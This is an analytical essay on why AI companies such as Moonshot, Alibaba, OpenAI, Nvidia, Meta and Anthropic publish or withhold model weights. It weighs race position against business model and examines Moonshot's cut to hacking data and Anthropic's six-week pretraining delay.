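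### Why a follower might give its model away

A company that trails in the race earns little from its model, so it loses little by publishing the weights. Suppose a batch of requests costs $1 to process. The leader charges $10 because its model can do work that no other model can. A follower charges $1.50 because its customers can get something similar elsewhere. Each sells 100 million batches a year. If either published its weights, other firms would host the model and push its price down to $1.20. The follower would lose $30 million a year and the leader would lose $880 million. If publishing also brought in $100 million a year through wider use and outside improvements, the follower would publish and the leader would not.

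The leader can keep charging $10 only while its model stays ahead. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are constantly catching up. It calls competition among open models brutal. A follower that keeps its weights private therefore has to compete with both the leader and many free models.

A free model can also force the leader to cut its prices for easier tasks. Investors seemed to fear something like this in July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Google's shares fell 4.4% in a day, according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. But the follower doesn't receive the money the leader loses. It benefits only if the leader then has less to spend on its next model, or if people who use the free model later buy something from the follower. Other followers get some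 of the same benefit without giving anything away, so forcing down the leader's prices is a weaker motive than the low cost of release.

A company's place in the race also affects which safety arguments it can honestly make. A follower can more easily say than a leader that its model adds little risk beyond that of existing models. We would therefore expect followers to be somewhat more open than leaders even if every developer cared only about safety.

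The race-position hypothesis and the business-model thesis overlap more than they seem to, because the amount a developer loses by publishing a model depends on both its sales and its lead. That loss is roughly the developer's sales multiplied by the extra price that customers pay because they can't get the model free. A company with no model sales therefore loses nothing, whatever its rank, and a company with no lead loses little even if it sells models, because it can't charge much extra.

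### Moonshot and Alibaba

The business-model thesis predicts that companies that trail in the race and sell access to their models will withhold their best model, while the race-position hypothesis predicts that they will publish it.

Moonshot depends heavily on API sales. 李 (2026), in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*, reported that its annual recurring revenue passed $300 million in June 2026 and that its API supplied more than 70% of its revenue. Moonshot still published the weights of its K3 model that July. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that it released those of an improved version, K3.1 Pro, in November. Moonshot was a follower by its own account, acknowledging in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reported that when K3.1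 Pro's weights came out, it ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' tasks.

Moonshot made its place in the race part of its safety argument. It argued that open models help more organisations secure their software, including old programs that few people inspect. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company also promised not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot considered the release acceptable partly because K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

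The weakness of this argument is that a slightly worse model may be more useful to a criminal if nobody can monitor it. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The rule would at least bind Moonshot if it took the lead. But if the race-position hypothesis is right, Moonshot would stop publishing then anyway, so we couldn't tell from that decision whether it was following its rule or its interests.

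Moonshot also had a practical reason to publish. Three days after it announced K3, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights let a developer reach customers through other companies' computers. US export controls on chips make this more attractive to Chinese developers. A company's commercial position includes what it must buy, so a broad version of the business-model thesis can explain Moonshot's openness. Moonshot also tried to keep some of the income. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, large companies that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement, but those that build K3 into a chatbot for their own customers do not.

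Alibaba is harder to explain. It runs online shops and a large cloud business, and sells access to its Qwen models. It had long published smaller Qwen models, but *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes a shift towards keeping the most capable ones closed. In August 2026, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first open model in its top Max line. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents this as Alibaba's answer to K3. On November 16 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, and Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that it kept the weights closed but promised smaller versions of the series soon.

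Alibaba was still a follower in November. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max came first in four of the 16 tests in Alibaba's launch post. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that in Alibaba's own charts the model scored 48.5 on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Alibaba nevertheless withheld its model's weights, less than two weeks after Moonshot had published its own. The race-position hypothesis predicts that Alibaba would be at least as willing to publish as Moonshot.

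Alibaba can serve customers from its own cloud, so it needs outside hosts less than Moonshot does. That helps to explain why the two companies differed in November, but not why Alibaba changed, since it already owned the cloud in August. A better explanation may be that Alibaba wanted a few months before competitors could study the new model's weights. Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of an older design, whereas Alibaba redesigned three main parts of Qwen4-Max and published few details about them. If so, neither Alibaba's place in the race nor its main source of income explains the change.

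Alibaba gave no safety reason for keeping the Max weights closed, and its launch post did not mention publishing them. A company can thus close its best model without adopting the safety doctrine we would expect from a company that sells closed models.

### OpenAI and Nvidia

OpenAI led the field and sold access to its models when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. The larger one performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller paid models. Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5, its best model, and kept the weights private. Both explanations predict that OpenAI would withhold GPT-5's weights, but neither, in its simple form, explains why it published any weights.

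Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He spoke soon after DeepSeek published R1, an open model close to OpenAI's best, and he expected OpenAI's lead to be smaller than in earlier years. This fits a version of the race-position hypothesis in which companies become more open as their lead shrinks. But OpenAI gave up little revenue by publishing gpt-oss, because customers who needed its best model still had to pay for it.

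OpenAI based its safety case for gpt-oss on an experiment in which its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still fell short of the level that OpenAI's safety policy classes as high risk, and it added little to what other open models could already do. This argument resembles Moonshot's, and it allowed a leading developer to publish a model that was itself behind the frontier.

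Nvidia sells chips and publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. It gains when people run more AI, whoever makes the models, because much of that AI runs on its chips. It was also behind in models, since Lambert's October 2026 comparison implied that many Chinese open-weight models were better than any of Nvidia's. Nvidia signed the July 2026 letter that defended open weights on the grounds that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'.

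Both explanations therefore predict Nvidia's openness. But if Nvidia ever built the world's best model, the race-position hypothesis predicts that it would keep the weights private, while the business-model thesis predicts that it would still publish them to sell more chips.

### Ten cases in four cells

The table shows whether each company published the weights of its best model at the time. It includes Meta before and after it began selling access to its models. In July 2024 Meta was behind the leaders and had almost no model sales. Its largest Llama 3.1 model scored 86 in SemiAnalysis's average of four tests, where the best result on each test counted as 100. By October 2026 Meta was still behind but had a paid API, and it published Muse Spark Open while keeping its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed.

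| | Sells access to its models | Does not sell access, or hardly does |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | OpenAI, August 2025: withheld (both explanations fit); Anthropic, November 2026: withheld (both fit) | No example |
| **Follower** | Anthropic, March 2023: withheld (business model fits); Alibaba, August 2026: published (race position fits); Meta, October 2026: withheld (business model fits); Moonshot, November 2026: published (race position fits); Alibaba, November 2026: withheld (business model fits) | Meta, July 2024: published (both fit); Apple, 2025: withheld (neither fits); Nvidia, October 2026: published (both fit) |

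The business-model thesis fits seven of the ten cases, and the race-position hypothesis fits six. Both fit the leaders that sell access and most of the followers that don't. Their predictions differ only for followers that sell access, where the business-model thesis fits three cases and the race-position hypothesis fits two. A one-case difference is too small to mean much, and counting Moonshot's July release of K3 as a separate case would leave each with three.

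Apple fits neither explanation, because it trailed its rivals and didn't sell access to its models, but still refused to publish the best ones. Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark in April 2026 doesn't fit either, unless we count the model sales Meta was planning. Both companies wanted to keep their products distinctive, and a company can want that whatever its place in the race and whether or not it sells models.

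No company leads the race without selling access to its models, perhaps because frontier models cost so much to build that developers need the income. Until one does, we can't tell whether leaders withhold their weights because they lead or because they sell access.

The race-position hypothesis explains companies' doctrines less well than their releases. In July 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "full AI communism". The hypothesis predicts such a remark from a company in the lead. Yet within days OpenAI and Google signed the letter defending open weights, and Anthropic was the only one of the three leading developers to refuse.

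Anthropic's warnings don't follow its place in the race either. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, when Anthropic trailed OpenAI. In 2026, when Anthropic was among the leaders, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* stressed how fast AI was progressing and how slowly politics moved. Critics often say such warnings are meant to protect Anthropic's market position, a charge that saanyaojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* describes and rejects. The 2023 statement doesn't refute the charge, because a company that is behind can also gain from slowing its competitors. But it is evidence against the idea that Anthropic began to stress danger because it had taken the lead.

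### What did Moonshot's caution cost?

If a company gives up money for safety, its doctrine may do more than describe its interests. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot gave up some of the model's ability to hack by removing security-related data from two stages of training. It had found that this ability grew with further training, partly because general programming data contained material on security.

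Moonshot then tested the effect by giving each version of the model the source code of real programs, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model had three attempts to use the flaw to run code of its own choosing. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81% and so failed twice as often. But K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the released version kept about five-sixths of the full-data version's improvement over K3.

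The cut probably cost Moonshot little business. Most customers want a model that writes software, and K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The cut did put Moonshot behind a direct competitor at hacking, since an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. Companies that test their own security might choose DeepSeek's model for that reason, but attackers might too, which limits how much the cut could improve safety.

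Moonshot may have gained enough with governments to offset what it lost. A week before the announcement, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws. Moonshot could hardly have retrained such a large model in a week, but it may have known that rules were coming. It was also under pressure abroad. The White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and British and American government institutes had jointly studied K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Possible sanctions gave Moonshot good reason to show restraint.

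There is less evidence that investors backed Moonshot because of the caution. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July, after seeking $1–2 billion, and attributes the money to excitement about K3's performance. Moonshot announced the cut three months later. Investors would still care about sanctions, particularly since Moonshot planned to list its shares in Hong Kong.

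Alibaba made a similar cut to the data for Qwen4-Max, even though it kept the weights private. According to Stan, it removed data meant to improve attack skills and kept data on finding and repairing flaws. A developer that hosts its model can block dangerous requests, so it needs such a cut less than one that publishes its weights. The two Chinese developers took the same precaution within a month but made opposite decisions about release, which suggests a shared cause such as the coming Chinese rules. They may also have reached the same view of the danger.

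### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic probably gave up more. On November 30, 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and it would continue smaller-scale research. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

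The six-week delay was about a third of the four-month gap that Epoch AI reported between the best closed and open models, so Anthropic could wait without losing its lead over free competitors. Google was a much closer competitor, and in October its best model had led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by only one point on a widely used index. If Google or OpenAI launched a better model during the delay, Anthropic could lose customers who would have little reason to return. The delay also applied only to Anthropic, unlike a safety rule that would raise its rivals' costs.

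A defender of the business-model thesis can answer that customers, regulators and recruits will repay the cost. Each group would do so for different reasons:

- Business customers may pay more for a secure model, though they have little reason to pay for preventing catastrophes.
- Regulators may trust a company that has restrained itself, which would help Anthropic when it asks for mandatory tests. But they might also decide that voluntary restraint makes such tests unnecessary.
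- Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work at Anthropic, and a few exceptional ones could be worth more than six weeks of sales.

Attracting recruits is the most plausible of these benefits, but it also depends most on the company's sincerity. Employees can see whether the company spends the six weeks on safety. If it didn't, the people it hoped to attract would be among the first to find out and leave. A cynical company would therefore find it harder to win over recruits than customers or regulators, who see less of what happens inside it.

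The reply is also too easy to make after the fact, since almost any sacrifice will please some group that matters to the company. Only the cost that the company never recovers is evidence of conviction, and outsiders can't measure that. They can, however, watch whether competitors do the same. OpenAI and Google sell to many of the same customers and try to hire many of the same researchers. If the gains from a six-week delay covered its cost, they would have a commercial reason to copy it.

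A company's sacrifice may be sincere and still achieve little. In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company can't slow a whole industry by itself, so the small estimate doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere. But it means that Anthropic's leaders could accept the delay without giving up much of what they believe AI will bring, including the income.
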